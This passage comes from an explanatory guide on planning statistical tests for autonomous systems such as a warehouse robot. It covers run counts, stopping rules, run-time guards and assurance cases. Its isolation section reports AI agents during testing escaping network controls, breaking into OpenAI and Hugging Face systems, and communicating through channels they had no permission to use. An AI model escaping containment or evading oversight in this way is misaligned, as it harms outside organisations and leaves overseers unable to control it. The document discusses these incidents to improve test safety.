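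The Department of Defense suggests reducing this work by separating safety-critical software from the rest, so that changes to the rest need only limited tests. This requires developers to design the system in modules. Five of the car company's engineers whom Song and colleagues consulted rated the importance of reusing evidence after updates at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They gave 2.8 to the question of which coverage figures amount to "enough testing" and 4.2 to the credibility of simulators.

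Claims that cover less need fewer runs. With 2,995 clean runs sampled from the usage distribution, the team can claim an overall rate below 1 in 1,000. But a class that makes up one run in 200 could still have a violation rate of almost 20%. The team can compromise by setting a bound for each class according to severity. If the 20 most dangerous classes need a bound of 1 in 10,000, the next 60 a bound of 1 in 1,000 and the other 120 a bound of 1 in 100, the team needs about 815,000 runs, nearly three-quarters of them for the first 20 classes.

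A threshold test takes even less machine time. To show that the robot delivers its load in at least 95% of runs, the team might need 2,000 runs, or 17 machine hours, while the 2 m rule needs 300 times as many runs.

### Staff, equipment and data

Few people have all the skills this work needs. The Department of Defense describes experienced testers who don't know autonomous technology, and software specialists who have never tested a military system. It wants statisticians, test engineers and experts in the system's task to design the tests together. The warehouse team also needs people to maintain the simulator, review alarms and run the physical tests.

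According to the guidebook, many test ranges date from an earlier generation of systems and lack the software, computing power and storage needed to test autonomous ones. It also describes realistic simulation tools as missing or immature, and the few good facilities as mostly serving only the project that built them. The guidebook does not list suitable ranges, laboratories and tools, which the Department of Defense has left for a separate addendum.

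A team can start with small, cheap robots that carry the same software, or put a real robot among simulated people and vehicles. The team also needs access to the software that makes the decisions. A supplier may refuse to share software or data that it considers proprietary, so the team should agree on access in the contract.

The budget should also cover storage and labelling. If each run produces 200 megabytes of recordings, 599,000 runs fill about 120 terabytes. People who understand the task have to label some of this data, and they must keep the test data separate from anything the developers use for training.

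The guidebook lists costs and limits for each method it recommends, including these:

| Method | Costs and limits |
|---|---|
| Simulation | High initial cost, too little accurate data for the models, a temptation to rely on the results too much |
| Real systems combined with simulated ones | Difficult integration, expensive tools |
| Small, cheap substitutes | Missed interactions that occur only in the full system |
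| Formal proof | Specialised expertise, heavy computation for large systems, poor fit with complex physical interactions |
| Run-time guard | Added complexity and computation, safety limits that are hard to define, further testing of the guard itself |
| Assurance case | Much time and effort, difficulty in judging overall confidence |

The Department of Defense expects the savings from fewer late repairs and failures to far exceed the cost of the whole process. It does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

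### Stopping rules and the pressure to stop early

The plan should state in advance what will end the tests and who makes that decision. For the warehouse robot, the rules might be:

- A class passes when the planned runs are complete and the violations are within the number allowed.
- A class fails as soon as the violations exceed that number, and any contact with a person or dummy fails the robot.
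- If the simulator or detector turns out to be faulty, the runs it affected don't count.
- If the robot leaves the test area, all tests stop until the team knows why.

The team can save money by starting with the classes it trusts least. If the violation rate in a class is 1 in 100, the first violation will appear after 100 runs on average, or 50 minutes of machine time.

The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges a conflict between fast results and credible ones. It warns against a "fail fast" culture of impatience, and against fixing safety problems only after they have caused a failure. In one example, commanders want an autonomous system for an upcoming operation. The system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it at once might save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether using it would be ethical.

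A stopping rule makes the decision visible, though it can't resolve that dilemma. Suppose the release date arrives when the warehouse team has completed 1,500 of the 2,995 runs in each class, all clean. These runs support a bound of 1 in 500 for each class. Declaring a pass would hide the extra risk, so the team should report that figure and let whoever asked for 1 in 1,000 decide whether to accept it.

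### When the number is out of reach

The plan requires that fewer than one run in a million involve the system touching a person. Showing this takes about three million runs without contact. A hundred computers could simulate them in ten days, but the team can't establish from the 400 physical runs that the simulator is accurate enough to support such a low rate. Doing all three million runs physically, at 15 minutes each, would take about 85 years on one track running day and night. The team therefore has to change the system, its use or the claim.

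Letting the robot do less is often the cheapest solution. If its owner closes some aisles to people while it works there, the robot has fewer chances to hit anyone, and the team can drop the scenario classes that involve people in those aisles. But the team then needs evidence that the robot stays where it should. Hawkins and colleagues require an argument that a system also remains safe outside its intended conditions, whether a person has taken control or the system has left those conditions by accident. If the robot drives through an open gate, all the dropped scenario classes become relevant again.

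Engineers can also prove that some components are correct. In model checking, a program examines every possible state of a finite model of the component. In theorem proving, engineers use software to construct a mathematical proof. They might prove that the robot's software sends a brake command within 50 milliseconds whenever the measured distance falls below a limit.

To use such a proof, the team has to divide the limit for the whole robot into requirements for its parts. According to Leahy and colleagues, engineers already do this for conventional systems, but research is needed on how to check whether the division is correct and complete for autonomous ones. If the team allots 60% of the tolerated violations to the sensors, 30% to the brakes and 10% to the software, a proof about the software covers only that last 10%.

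A run-time guard can reduce the number of tests much more. Suppose the main software gives a dangerous command in fewer than one run in 1,000, and the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those commands. If the two fail independently, violations occur in fewer than one run in a million. The team can support each figure with 2,995 failure-free trials, or about 6,000 in total, instead of the three million needed to test the combined rate directly. Since each figure has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90%.

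Shared causes make the result much worse, as they did for the robot's two cameras. If 1% of the dangerous commands have a cause that also disables the guard, violations could occur in up to one run in 91,000.

The guard also needs a safe response. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it can't by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid dangerous conditions or stop altogether.

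Another option is to release the system in stages. Under what the Department of Defense calls task-based certification, testers approve a system for a few tasks and add others as the evidence grows, much as human operators gain qualifications one at a time. Ten robots that each make 50 trips a day at one site complete 15,000 trips in a month. If reliable monitoring finds no violations, the trips support an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the violation rate at that site. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the staff there will be exposed to about 15 violations. That may be tolerable for the 2 m rule if they know about the trial and have agreed to it, but a trial like this is a poor way to measure how often a robot hits people.

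The last option is not to release the robot. If no result could lead to this, the tests would only delay the release, so the plan should say which results would stop it, such as a collision that the guard should have prevented and that the developers can't explain.

### Isolation as a resource

A test can cause the harm that the prohibition is meant to prevent. Teams that test robots protect people with fences, soft dummies and an emergency stop. Teams that test a language-model agent need a network with no route to live systems, accounts without real money or data, a monitor that the agent can't change, and somebody on duty who can shut everything down. These safeguards take money and staff time, so the budget should include them.

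The Department of Defense points out that testers often have to start before anyone fully understands a system's risks. It recommends run-time guards partly because they let testers try dangerous situations more safely. But testers measuring what a language model can do often switch off its usual safeguards, and they then have to isolate the model more strongly.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident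 as unsafe.

The isolation between agents also failed. The agents used shared infrastructure and communicated through channels they had no permission to use, so even clean runs would not have been independent evidence.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as a failure of security. A rule that stopped all tests after the first escape might have prevented the later ones, if somebody had noticed the first and had the authority to apply the rule.

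Anthropic disclosed that its agents had reached the systems of three real organisations during tests in 2026. OpenAI had the same problem, and announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A schedule with no spare time puts testers under pressure to resume before they have found the cause of such an escape.

OpenAI's plan for preventing another breach includes stricter limits on network access, several layers of confinement, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. Other test teams can put these measures in place before their first run. They can also check the isolation by having a harmless program inside the test environment try to contact an outside address they control. The attempt should fail, and the monitor should raise an alarm.

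### Who should test

Developers know their system best and can test it every day, but they also have the most to gain if it passes. The Department of Defense wrote its guidebook mainly for independent government testers and recommends government-owned simulators. It also recommends a single team that tests continuously with the developers, which makes it harder for testers to stay independent.

One solution is to let the developers do most of the runs and have outsiders check them. The outsiders can write held-out scenarios, plant violations and decide when the stopping rules apply. They can also repeat a random sample of the developers' runs. If they repeat 6,000 of the 599,000 and every verdict matches, they can be 95% confident that repeating them all would change fewer than one verdict in 2,000.

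Outside reviewers can examine only what their client lets them see. After the July breach, OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check what the models had done on its own and other networks. It also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, according to updates to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened in that week, but the behaviour had emerged in May. The public must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs it missed. Agreements with reviewers should let them extend the period if the evidence leads further back.

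### Writing the assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that links the evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable. If the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

Hawkins and colleagues begin with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. They then argue separately about its operation inside and outside its intended conditions. For operation inside those conditions, the developers have to show that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified by specifying safe behaviour and building a system that meets the specification. They also have to argue that the list of scenarios can be trusted.

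The Department of Defense also wants the team to record possible objections, which it calls "defeaters", and to answer them. Part of the case for the warehouse robot's 2 m rule might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each class | 599,000 clean simulated runs | The simulated brakes may be too good |
| The simulator is accurate enough | 400 physical runs | Few of them may have been on wet floors |
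| The detector finds most violations | It found 186 of 200 planted ones | Real violations may look different |
| The 200 classes cover the robot's work | Site visits, recordings and held-out scenarios | Somebody may have forgotten the cold store |
| The robot stays in its permitted area | Tests at every gate | Staff may carry it elsewhere |

The team should draft this table before testing begins, because an empty cell in the evidence column shows that a test is missing from the plan. The team may not be able to answer every objection. If only three physical runs were on wet floors, it can add more, exclude wet floors from the claim, or admit that the claim is weak there.

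The case also depends on what "sufficiently safe" means. Hawkins and colleagues assume an acceptable definition already exists, because writing one involves law, ethics and attitudes to risk, which their method doesn't cover. If the robot's makers, its buyers and the people who work beside it haven't agreed on a definition, they may accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether to release the robot.
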